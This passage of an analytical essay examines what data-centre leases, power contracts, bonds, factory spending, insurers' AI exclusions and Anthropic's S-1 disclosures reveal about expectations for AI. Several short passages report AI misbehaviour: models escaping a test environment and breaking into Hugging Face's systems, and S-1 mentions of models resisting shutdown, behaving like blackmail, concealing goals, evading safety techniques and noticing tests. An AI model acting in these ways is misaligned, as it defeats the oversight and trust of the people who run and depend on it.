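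Meta will rent the whole campus once construction is complete, on leases with an initial term of four years and options to extend. Those terms would suit a company that feared AI demand might soon collapse, but Meta also gave the joint venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. Subject to certain conditions, if Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it and the campus is worth too little at the time, Meta must make up part of the loss, up to a cap.

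For example, suppose the guaranteed value is $20 billion when Meta leaves. Meta pays $8 billion if the campus is then worth $12 billion, and nothing if it is worth $25 billion.

Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that this promise fuelled a bidding war among lenders, and that the arrangement kept the debt off Meta's books. Meta later agreed a similar deal with the asset manager BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta can extend its four-year leases there four times, for a total of 20 years. The guarantee starts from a threshold of about $13 billion, slightly more than the $12.5 billion of debt, and it falls over time. The lenders are therefore relying on Meta for much longer than four years.

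Even a confident tenant can prefer a short lease with renewals. Suppose the next four years on a campus cost $10 billion in rent, and the space is worth $16 billion to the tenant if demand is strong and $4 billion if it is weak. A tenant with a long lease gains $6 billion if demand is strong and loses $6 billion if it is weak. A tenant with a short lease can leave if demand is weak by paying $3 billion under a guarantee, which halves the loss. If the landlord charges an extra $0.5 billion for that flexibility, it is worth buying whenever the chance of weak demand is above one in six, so a tenant that is 80% sure of strong demand would still choose the short lease.

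In July 2026, only nine months after the Hyperion deal, Meta took on about $68 billion of leases for other data centres on very different terms of 18 to 20 years, according to BTW Media. Meta's managers are unlikely to have changed their view of AI enough in that time to explain the difference, so the length of each lease probably depended more on what the landlord and lenders wanted.

A building also lasts longer than the chips inside it. Epoch AI reports that Fluidstack rents the buildings at Lake Mariner for ten years, with two five-year options to extend. Anthropic's chip lease there lasts only five years.

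### Leases that have not started

A company can sign a lease years before the landlord finishes the building. US accounting rules keep such a lease off the balance sheet until the company can use the space, so companies report the future payments in a footnote. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) adds up about $1.3 trillion of these payments in the latest filings from Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet's total rose by 53% in one quarter.

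Microsoft had $92.7 billion of these leases in June 2025. *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍*, a Chinese-language report by Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙), puts the total at $196.6 billion in March 2026 and $329.1 billion in June 2026. The June 2026 total is more than seven times the $45.2 billion of capital spending that Microsoft reported for the following quarter (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

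Microsoft's leases in the June total run for up to 20 years and start between its 2027 and 2033 financial years, so the last could continue into the 2050s. BTW Media notes that some still depend on conditions in the contracts. Sean points out that the footnote total adds up future payments without discounting later ones, and that payments begin only after the landlord hands over the building.

Microsoft could afford these leases even if AI disappointed. It reported a profit of $133.7 billion for the year to June 2026, so the leases' $329.1 billion total equals about two and a half years of profit. It could also use the space for other customers. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes Nadella saying in October 2025 that serving only one kind of demand was "not really a long-term business we want to be in".

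Recent demand explains much of the increase. Bao reports that Microsoft paused some of its leasing for much of 2025, and that some customers then went to competitors because Microsoft had too little capacity. Microsoft now plans to expand its capacity from about 12 gigawatts to more than 38 by 2032. The plan is good evidence that Microsoft expects demand for computing to last into the 2030s, but it is not good evidence of when the company expects AGI.

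### Do 20-year power contracts contradict short timelines?

In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor that the power company Constellation planned to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation expected to spend about $1.6 billion on the restart, and a long contract assured it of a buyer. The contract's length therefore reflects Constellation's needs as well as how long Microsoft expected to use the power.

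Microsoft could probably resell electricity it didn't need. The reactor has a capacity of 835 megawatts and would produce about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year if it ran 90% of the time. The companies did not publish the price. If Microsoft paid $100 per megawatt-hour and could resell the electricity for only $60, it would lose about $260 million a year, or 0.2% of its latest annual profit. Microsoft could accept that risk without a firm opinion about how much electricity it will need in the 2040s.

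The contract would be strange only if Microsoft expected electricity to stop being valuable. AGI would run on electricity, so a company that expected AGI soon would have more reason to secure a supply than one that expected ordinary growth.

### Alphabet's century bond

Alphabet's 100-year bond raised £1 billion at an interest rate of about 6%. Pension funds and life insurers often buy very long bonds because they owe customers payments decades from now and want a predictable income. They don't need a view about AI in 2126 to buy one.

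The final repayment also matters much less than its date suggests. At 6% interest, £1 billion due in a hundred years is worth only about £3 million today. The first 20 years of interest payments provide 69% of the bond's value. A buyer is therefore mostly counting on Alphabet to pay interest until the 2040s.

On the borrower's side, an executive who expected AGI by 2030 would have had a good reason to sell the century bond, provided that the company survived and still had to pay its debts. In Wachter and Wachter's model, rapid AI growth pushes interest rates up. If market rates rose to 10%, a century bond paying 6% would fall to about 60% of its original price. Alphabet could then buy back £1 billion of debt for about £600 million, and the bondholders would bear the loss.

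The bond is weak evidence that its buyers did not expect short timelines, because anyone who was sure that interest rates would soon jump should have refused it. But an insurer that owes fixed payments in the 2060s might have bought it anyway and accepted the loss, because the same rise in rates would make its own obligations cheaper to cover. The same reasoning applies to the 40-year bonds that Meta and Oracle sold in 2025.

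### Factories for chips, memory and turbines

Manufacturers further down the supply chain provide separate evidence. Many remember earlier booms that ended badly, and they have to build factories years before they can sell anything made there.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned in January 2026 to spend $52–56 billion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster" for the company. He had asked the cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses. Wei said a new factory takes two to three years to build, so most of the added supply would arrive in 2028 or later.

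For example, a company that started building a $20 billion factory in 2026, took three years to finish it and then earned $4 billion a year from it would recover its cost in 2034, eight years after construction began. If demand collapsed after two years of production, the company would still be $12 billion short.

TSMC planned to increase its capital spending by between 27% and 37%, while the five big US spenders, which buy from TSMC's largest customers, were on course to nearly double theirs. TSMC may doubt that the boom will last, but it also has few serious competitors for advanced chips, so it loses less from building too little than a cloud company does. It can also use many of its factories to make chips for phones and ordinary computers, so its expansion isn't purely a bet on AI.

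Memory makers have more recent reasons for caution. SK Hynix, which makes much of the fast memory in AI chips, had an operating loss of nearly 8 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023, when memory prices collapsed. In December 2025, its US competitor Micron raised its planned spending for the 2026 financial year from $18 billion to $20 billion. Micron expected its first new factory in Idaho to start producing in mid-2027 and its New York site to start supplying memory in 2030 or later. Government subsidies pay for some of this construction, which reduces what Micron would lose if demand fell.

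Some component makers protect themselves by asking customers for money in advance. Suppose a factory costs $10 billion and brings in $20 billion if demand lasts and nothing if it doesn't. To justify building it, the maker needs to believe demand has at least a 50% chance of lasting. If customers pay $4 billion of the $20 billion up front and can't get it back, the maker keeps that money even if demand fails, and the required probability falls to 37.5%. The expansion is then weaker evidence of the maker's confidence and stronger evidence of its customers'.

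GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had orders and reservations for 83 gigawatts of turbines at the end of 2025, or roughly four years of planned production. It planned to produce about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026 and only a fifth more, 24 gigawatts, from 2028. Turbine makers had expanded for a boom in US power plants around 2000, and orders then collapsed.

GE Vernova's caution is weak evidence that it doubts AI demand will last, because a company with a long queue of orders can raise prices instead of building factories. GE Vernova also charges customers non-refundable fees to reserve a place in the queue. If AI demand fades before 2030, those customers will lose their fees or own turbines they no longer need, while GE Vernova will have relatively little unused factory space.

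## What do insurers' AI exclusions say about the chance of catastrophe?

Insurers can lose money if AI succeeds and then causes harm, while chip makers and cloud companies lose money mainly if AI disappoints. Insurers' choices may therefore reveal more about how dangerous they expect AI to be. Since 2025, dozens of US insurers have sought permission to add AI exclusions, which remove certain AI-related losses from a policy's cover. Insurers often exclude dangers that they consider very unlikely, so these exclusions don't necessarily mean that they are preparing for a catastrophe.

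### What the wording removes

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or causes certain other harms, such as defamation. Many US insurers base these policies on standard wording from the data company Verisk. In January 2026, Verisk gave them three optional forms that exclude losses linked to generative AI. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article for insurance agents, Verisk defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code.

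The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for policies that protect company directors, professionals and the people who manage employee benefits.

| Exclusion | Policy it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI |
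| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors', professional and fiduciary liability | Any claim arising out of the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone |

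If a restaurant's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a dish contained no nuts, and the customer had an allergic reaction, CG 40 47 would exclude the claim from coverage, but under CG 40 48 the insurer would still have to pay. Either form would exclude a claim that the chatbot had falsely accused a rival restaurant of serving spoiled fish.

National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the full wording of Berkley's exclusion. The exclusion removes coverage for claims about a company's failure to spot content that someone else made with AI, promises made by its chatbot, and its own statements on how AI might threaten its business. Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could include a spam filter.

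In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats. They judged that Berkley's wording excludes 39 of the threats from coverage and that Verisk's forms exclude only three. A court could, however, read the phrase "arising out of" in those forms much more broadly.

Nobody yet knows how courts will read these exclusions. In a paper for the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) points out that Berkley's wording applies even to alleged use of AI, so a company might lose its cover just because a complaint against it mentions AI. *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, by the law firm Jones Day, advises policyholders to fight such readings, because courts traditionally interpret exclusions narrowly.

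All four exclusions apply to small claims as well as large ones. An insurer that feared only a catastrophe would have had no reason to exclude small claims, such as one over a chatbot's insult.

### How many insurers use them?

US insurers generally file new wording with state regulators before they use it. Allen reports that more than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed AI exclusions, and that regulators have approved over 80% of requests. The companies filing include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG.

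Filing an exclusion costs little and doesn't commit an insurer to using it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. An approved form lets AIG act quickly if claims start to rise, so it might want one even if it thought a rise was unlikely.

Insurers have adopted Verisk's AI exclusions more slowly than some people expected. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance seller Testudo, told Big "I" that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. He had a reason to talk up the trend, since customers who lose their ordinary cover may come to Testudo. In November 2026, *Viewpoint* (Phillips, 2026), an opinion article in the trade press, said that some of the insurers that had filed exclusions had still not put them into use. Others don't mention AI in their policies at all. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes,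 2026) described a market that was split on coverage and had no clear standard yet.

There seems to be no public count of policies with the exclusions. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Business policies usually renew once a year, so an insurer that decided in autumn 2026 to use a form might not apply it to some customers until late 2027.

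Two attempts to map insurers' coverage of AI risks seem to conflict. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, published a table matching 14 AI risks with eight common types of business insurance. Allen counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Leung and colleagues found 461 combinations of threat and insurance product on which insurers had taken a visible position. Insurers advertised cover in 53% of them, left coverage unclear in 28% and excluded the threat in 20%.

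The difference comes largely from what each table includes. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the seller's marketing named it, and more than half of the products they studied are specialist AI policies. The Geneva Association looked at ordinary policies, some of which never covered the loss in question. Patent infringement, for instance, needs a specialist policy whether or not AI is involved. So the 90 exclusions partly reflect how insurers have always divided risks among policies.

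Cyber insurance fits least well with the view that insurers are preparing for an AI disaster. These policies would have to pay for many of the losses from a large attack by AI agents. Yet *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, describes them as the most stable source of AI cover and notes that some insurers have added wording to confirm that they will pay for AI-driven attacks.

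### Why exclude a risk that may be small?

Insurers price car insurance using records of millions of accidents, but for AI they have a handful of very different cases. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's bad advice, fraudsters used deepfake video to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The average of these losses would be a poor guide to the next claim. A 2025 survey of 144 participants by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, found that most answers rested on opinion instead of data.

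Insurers also can't easily see how a customer uses AI. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful and have a 0.05% yearly chance of losing $1 million, while the careless half have a 0.15% chance. The average expected loss is $1,000, so the insurer needs to charge at least that much. If it charges $1,000, careful customers, whose expected loss is only $500, may not buy. The insurer would then lose an average of $500 on each policy it sells to the careless ones. It may do better to exclude AI altogether, even though the average risk across all customers is only one in a thousand.

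Older policies create a different problem, known as "silent" cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may be silent (reported by Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Insurers never charged for this risk, and an exclusion stops them from covering it for free.

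Even when an AI agent clearly caused the damage, it may be unclear who should pay. The business using the agent can blame the developer, and the developer can reply that the business set it up badly. Allen notes that OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the previous 12 months of fees, except for intellectual property claims. If a customer paid OpenAI $200,000 in that period and its agent caused $5 million of damage, the customer could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, and its own insurer might have to pay the rest.

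### How correlation makes a small risk uninsurable

Losses are correlated when one cause harms many policyholders at once. Correlation can make a risk uninsurable without raising the average loss.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies of $1 million, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a full loss. The insurer expects to pay

10,000 × 0.001 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually face somewhere around ten claims. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is

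$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ $3.2 million.

With $21 million available, the insurer could pay every claim in more than 999 years out of 1,000.

Now suppose every customer relies on the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw that would hit all of them together. Each customer still has a 0.1% chance of a loss, and the insurer still pays $10 million a year on average. But it will pay nothing in 999 years out of 1,000, and $10 billion in the other. The standard deviation is now about $316 million, a hundred times as large.

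The price changes just as sharply. Suppose the insurer wants enough money on hand to pay these claims, and its investors require an extra 10% a year for tying that money up. With independent losses, it needs to charge about $1,210 per policy, which covers $1,000 in expected claims and $210 for investors. With the shared flaw, it has to hold $10 billion and charge about $101,000 per policy. Hardly anyone would pay that to avoid an average loss of $1,000, so the insurer would probably exclude the risk.

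This makes the exclusion a very poor guide to probability. If the insurer thought the shared flaw was ten times less likely, expected claims would fall to $100 per policy. But it would still need the $10 billion, so the price would fall only from $101,000 to $100,100, and the insurer would exclude the risk at either probability.

Insurers normally buy insurance from reinsurers, which spread losses across many companies and countries, but this helps less when one flaw can affect all of those companies and countries. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that failures in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon similarly told the Financial Times that insurers could afford a very large loss at one company, but not a mistake by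 an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Chubb seems to have aimed its wording at this danger. The technology journalist James reports that Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excluded any event that could cause "widespread" incidents at the same time. Suppose half of each customer's 0.1% risk comes from a shared flaw and half from the customer's own mistakes. Excluding widespread events would leave Chubb with independent claims totaling $5 million in an average year, which it could easily insure. Chubb's wording is better evidence that insurers fear correlated losses than Verisk's forms are, because those forms exclude isolated claims too.

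### Which losses worry insurers?

Insurers mostly talk about lawsuits. Gallagher reports that US lawsuits involving generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, from a low level. Carrier Management notes that the data came from Testudo, which sells insurance against such suits. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and privacy and personal data misuse claims 10.2%.

Current lawsuits against AI companies give insurers ample reason to write AI exclusions, even if insurers give no thought to humans losing control of AI. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI search summaries published false claims about it. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI.

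In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That announcement can't have prompted Verisk to draft exclusions for AI agents, because Verisk had confirmed 11 days earlier that it was doing so. If Verisk's new wording singles out agents that act without instructions, it will be better evidence than the current forms that insurers worry about losing control of AI.

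People in the industry do discuss larger disasters. The AIUC report describes a severe AI event that causes around $100 billion in direct losses, though Rosanes stresses that this is a scenario and not a forecast. By comparison, the September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $40 billion. The report also discusses biological and nuclear weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI, but treats these as needing separate kinds of insurance. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report, so it partly reflects views from inside AI companies.

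An insurer would probably file Verisk's AI exclusion forms whether it gave an AI takeover a 10% chance or gave it no chance but expected more defamation suits. Filing them is therefore weak evidence of what an insurer believes about takeover. Insurers also gain nothing by excluding human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### What happened after earlier exclusions

When US companies began planning nuclear power stations in the 1950s, private insurers alone would not cover them at a price the companies could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under today's version, each operator buys private insurance and all the operators share the cost of a larger accident, with government backing. Home insurance policies still commonly exclude nuclear accidents.

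Liability insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at a US commercial reactor. Property insurers paid the plant's owner about $300 million towards the clean-up. The insurers' earlier refusal poorly predicted liability claims from US reactors, but it was reasonable given how large a loss could be, as Chernobyl and Fukushima later showed.

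Insurers have long excluded war from ordinary property policies because it can destroy many buildings at once, though shipowners and airlines can buy separate war cover. The exclusion proved hard to apply to cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US government blamed on the Russian military, spread around the world and damaged the drug maker Merck. Merck claimed roughly $1.4 billion, and its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the case settled in January 2024. An AI exclusion could fail in the same way if insurers did not foresee how AI would cause the damage.

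Insurers sold the first narrow cyber policies in the late 1990s, then removed digital losses from general liability policies while specialists built a separate market. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers the claims history they needed. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, put US cyber insurance at $16.6 billion a year and expect AI cover to grow in a similar way. They think worries about whether AI is insurable will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted".

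But insurers still haven't worked out how to cover a cyber catastrophe. At an industry event, the insurance executive Mike McGavick said that companies should not avoid AI, but that insurers would need government support for cyber risk because they lack the money to cover the worst cases (Carrier Management, 2026).

AI insurance could well divide along the same line. Specialist insurers would cover a chatbot's mistakes, while an industry pool or a government would have to cover a failure shared by thousands of companies. Insurers excluded nuclear accidents, war and cyberattacks for different reasons, and an observer could not have predicted from the exclusions alone which of these would produce frequent claims.

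### Insurers that sell AI cover

Some insurers instead sell affirmative cover, which expressly promises to pay for losses caused by AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has done so since 2018. It agrees with the customer on how accurate an AI system should be, and pays if the system does worse.

Suppose a company guarantees that its fraud detector will miss no more than 2% of fraudulent payments. If the detector misses 5%, the company has to compensate its clients and can claim the money from Munich Re. This works because both sides can measure the failure and the contract limits the loss. Such insurance covers a fairly narrow set of dangers, which Leung and colleagues put at 12 of their 55 threats.

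Armilla began selling broader liability cover in April 2025, backed by insurers including Chaucer, which operates at Lloyd's. The cover pays up to $25 million per customer when AI performs badly, gives false answers or breaks regulations.

Testudo, which also sells through Lloyd's, started in January 2026. It covers mistakes in AI output, defamation, copyright and trademark infringement, bodily injury, property damage and accidental disclosure of private data. When Testudo described its plans to Big "I", it said it would not yet insure AI developers or companies that customise the underlying models.

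The insurer AXA XL made almost the reverse choice when it added generative AI to one of its cyber policies in October 2024. The addition covers only companies that develop or deploy their own models, not those that use services such as ChatGPT. Testudo prices its policies from records of past lawsuits, most of which it can look up, while AXA XL can more easily inspect a system that its customer controls. Each company excludes a risk that the other covers, so neither exclusion is good evidence that the risk is especially high.

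AIUC offers the largest published limit among the specialists, $50 million per customer. It requires customers' AI agents to pass AIUC's safety standard, with outside tests every three months. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and that another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of the AI evaluator METR. Two people who know the labs unusually well evidently think ordinary failures of AI agents are insurable.

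However, Armilla, Testudo and AIUC mainly design and sell policies, and much of the money at risk belongs to the established insurers that back them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that the insurer Beazley backs AIUC's policies. If claims were far higher than expected, AIUC could lose its business, but Beazley would have to pay the claims. Munich Re covers AI with its own money, which is stronger evidence of confidence.

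A limit also caps only what an insurer owes a single customer. If 200 customers with $50 million policies all suffered a full loss from the same flaw, their insurers would owe $10 billion in total. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses when one failure harms customers of many insurers.

Premiums would be better evidence of what insurers expect than limits are. To make a profit, an insurer that charged $250,000 a year for $25 million of cover would have to expect claims to average less than 1% of the limit per year. But insurers don't publish enough prices to make this calculation for the whole market. Low premiums could also mean that insurers are competing for customers. Allen cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to check their customers' security.

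Buyers haven't spent much on insuring against their own worries about AI either. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who choose insurance for companies, more than 90% said they needed AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026), Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty, said he expected harder conversations about potential losses and budgets.

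### Will exclusions slow AI down?

In a September 2026 CSIS paper, Allen argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the US. Fire insurers made buildings safer by refusing to cover owners who ignored safety codes, but he thinks AI insurers are mostly withdrawing without telling businesses how to qualify for cover. He warns that many companies will treat an uninsurable activity almost as if it were illegal.

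So far, businesses haven't behaved that way. Phillips cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations reported using AI regularly in at least one part of their business. Many of them may still have silent cover or may not have noticed an exclusion. So Allen could still be right if insurers start using the forms they have filed.

He recommends four measures:

- a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the confidential system through which US pilots report near misses;
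- a group of state and federal officials to advise on how broad exclusions should be, and to set a deadline for insurers to state which policies cover AI;
- a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses, above layers paid for by insurers and the AI industry;
- licensed independent organisations to check AI systems.

The last proposal deserves some caution because the nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and sponsored the paper. The database is easier to support, since Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to collect standardised incident data, even though they doubt that insurers will make AI safer.

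Others in the industry agree with Allen that exclusions can go too far, but they sound less alarmed. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". The same Reuters report, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), also quotes him describing "very limited claim activity to date". His colleague Nick Studer was not certain that AI posed any risk the insurance market had never considered. Marsh earns money by arranging policies, so it has a reason to want insurers to keep covering AI.

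Lam defended the exclusions, telling Insurance Journal that an insurer might refuse to cover a business at all without them. On his account, an insurer that adds Verisk's form may be trying to keep a customer whose other risks it understands well.

Under the proposed backstop, private insurers would not cover most of the losses from a true catastrophe. Allen describes a version from AIUC with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, the government or the victims would bear almost $80 billion of the losses in AIUC's $100 billion scenario. Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover the company's risks.

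The AIUC report also suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn extra interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. These could measure belief much better than an exclusion does. Suppose investors accepted an extra 3% a year on a bond that would become worthless if AI caused more than $100 billion of insured losses. Unless they had some other reason to buy it, they would have to think the chance of such a loss was at most about 3% a year.

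## What do labs tell investors about catastrophe and insurance?

AI labs that sell shares to the public also have to describe the dangers of AI to investors, as "risk factors" in a securities filing. In its S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors about catastrophe, models that misbehave and losses too large to insure.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's most quoted warning is conditional. Its SEC filing said people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The concern applied particularly to systems that people misuse, copy or turn into weapons, or that act with a high degree of autonomy.

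Other passages deal with misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic mentioned attempts to "resist shutdown" and behaviour "resembling blackmail", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic also described a danger in relying on its own AI model, Claude, which writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that misaligned behaviour could "undermine that work" or introduce weaknesses into the training of future models.

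Some of the disclosures concern things that have already happened.

| Subject | What Anthropic reports as fact | What it says may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | They are incomplete, and people have got around them | They may fail again |
| Weapons | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons | It expects future models to show them too |
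| Hidden behaviour | Its models have got better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their goals | It may become less able to measure how well aligned they are |
| Insurance | Its insurance did not pay for all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement | The whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe |

The middle column is better evidence of what Anthropic believes, because a company must have seen a failure to report it, while any company can write that its product might one day cause a disaster.

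### Why companies list remote dangers

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who sue over an omission from an S-1 don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If an accident halved the value of the $81.3 billion of shares that Anthropic sold in November, and a court found that the S-1 had omitted the danger, the damages could reach about $40 billion, minus any part of the fall that had other causes.

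The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states, so much of the pressure on a company to make its prospectus accurate comes from the threat of lawsuits.

The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether investors need to know about an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. At Anthropic's mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of almost $1 billion, which a careful lawyer would want to disclose. The lawyer might write the same paragraph for a 10% chance, an expected loss of $96.5 billion, so investors may not be able to tell from the disclosure how likely the company thinks the loss is.

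The paragraph alone is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose 95% of labs that put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would include such a warning, and so would 85% of labs that put it at 0.1%. Reading the warning should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance that Anthropic holds the higher view from 20% to only about 22%.

The courts have also given companies a reason to report past failures. Alphabet knew in 2018 that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' data, but continued to describe such problems to investors only as possibilities. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. That may be why Anthropic wrote both that people "have been" getting around its safeguards and that they might do so in future.

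Anthropic had another reason to mention extinction. Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, had publicly said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade. Before the S-1 came out, the website The State of AI argued that playing down the danger might be legally riskier than disclosing it, because Hubinger's statement would contradict the filing. Anthropic acknowledged that people "within our organization" were concerned, which gives it some protection against the charge that the filing contradicts its own staff.

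But a warning can also help people who sue over injuries. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, expects lawyers to cite Anthropic's warning in court, where it could help show that the company had foreseen the harm. The warning therefore creates a little more legal exposure than most risk factors do, which makes it slightly better evidence of concern. The added exposure is probably small, because lawyers could already quote many passages from Amodei's essays for the same purpose.

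### How rivals describe the danger

Reuters found that few companies, if any, had suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction, so Anthropic's warning of extinction may reveal something about its beliefs. It would reveal nothing about them if the law required every AI company to give that warning.

In their annual reports for the 2024 financial year, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta mostly described AI as a source of ordinary legal and commercial risks, such as inaccurate output, bias, copyright claims and privacy breaches. Microsoft also mentioned possible harm to society. None of the three warned of human extinction. Demis Hassabis, the head of Alphabet's Google DeepMind, had signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but Alphabet evidently did not think it had to warn shareholders of that risk.

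Those reports came before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so timing may explain part of the difference. The three companies also earn most of their money from other products, so AI's dangers matter less to their investors.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a closer match because it also filed an S-1 in 2026. The Straits Times reports that risk factors filled about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of SpaceX's prospectus, or 14%. In Anthropic's draft they filled about 80 of 261 pages, or 31%, compared with 48 pages on the business. SpaceX's risk factors also cover rockets and satellites, so AI risks must take up less than 14% of the pages.

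Page counts are a crude measure, though, because Anthropic's risk factors also cover its dispute with the Pentagon, competition and an unusual system of voting shares. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks, which may be more revealing than the page count. A company that expected to sell ordinary office software would have little reason to worry about a government takeover.

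The rivals' silence makes Anthropic's warning more informative. If only 40% of labs with the low estimate would include such a warning, instead of 85%, the reader in the earlier example should move from 20% to about 37%. That is still far from proof, partly because Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and would have looked odd saying nothing.

### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

Mowshowitz read the S-1 closely and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats misalignment as an ordinary technical problem. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

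The wording partly supports him. Anthropic wrote "we believe" when it predicted that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did, but "concerns have been raised" when it discussed extinction. It also gave no probability, although Amodei had given one for catastrophe on a podcast. Semafor's article *How do you price the end of the world?* offers a blunter version, drafted for fun, in which a company cannot guarantee that its products will not "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

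Anthropic was more direct elsewhere in the S-1, telling investors that its models' ability to notice when someone is testing them creates "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. This could put off customers as well as investors, and a company that only wanted to meet its legal duties could have been vaguer. Anthropic therefore seems sincere in the S-1 about particular failures and restrained about what they might lead to. Lawyers could produce that pattern whatever Amodei privately thinks, because they can document a failed safeguard but not a forecast of extinction.

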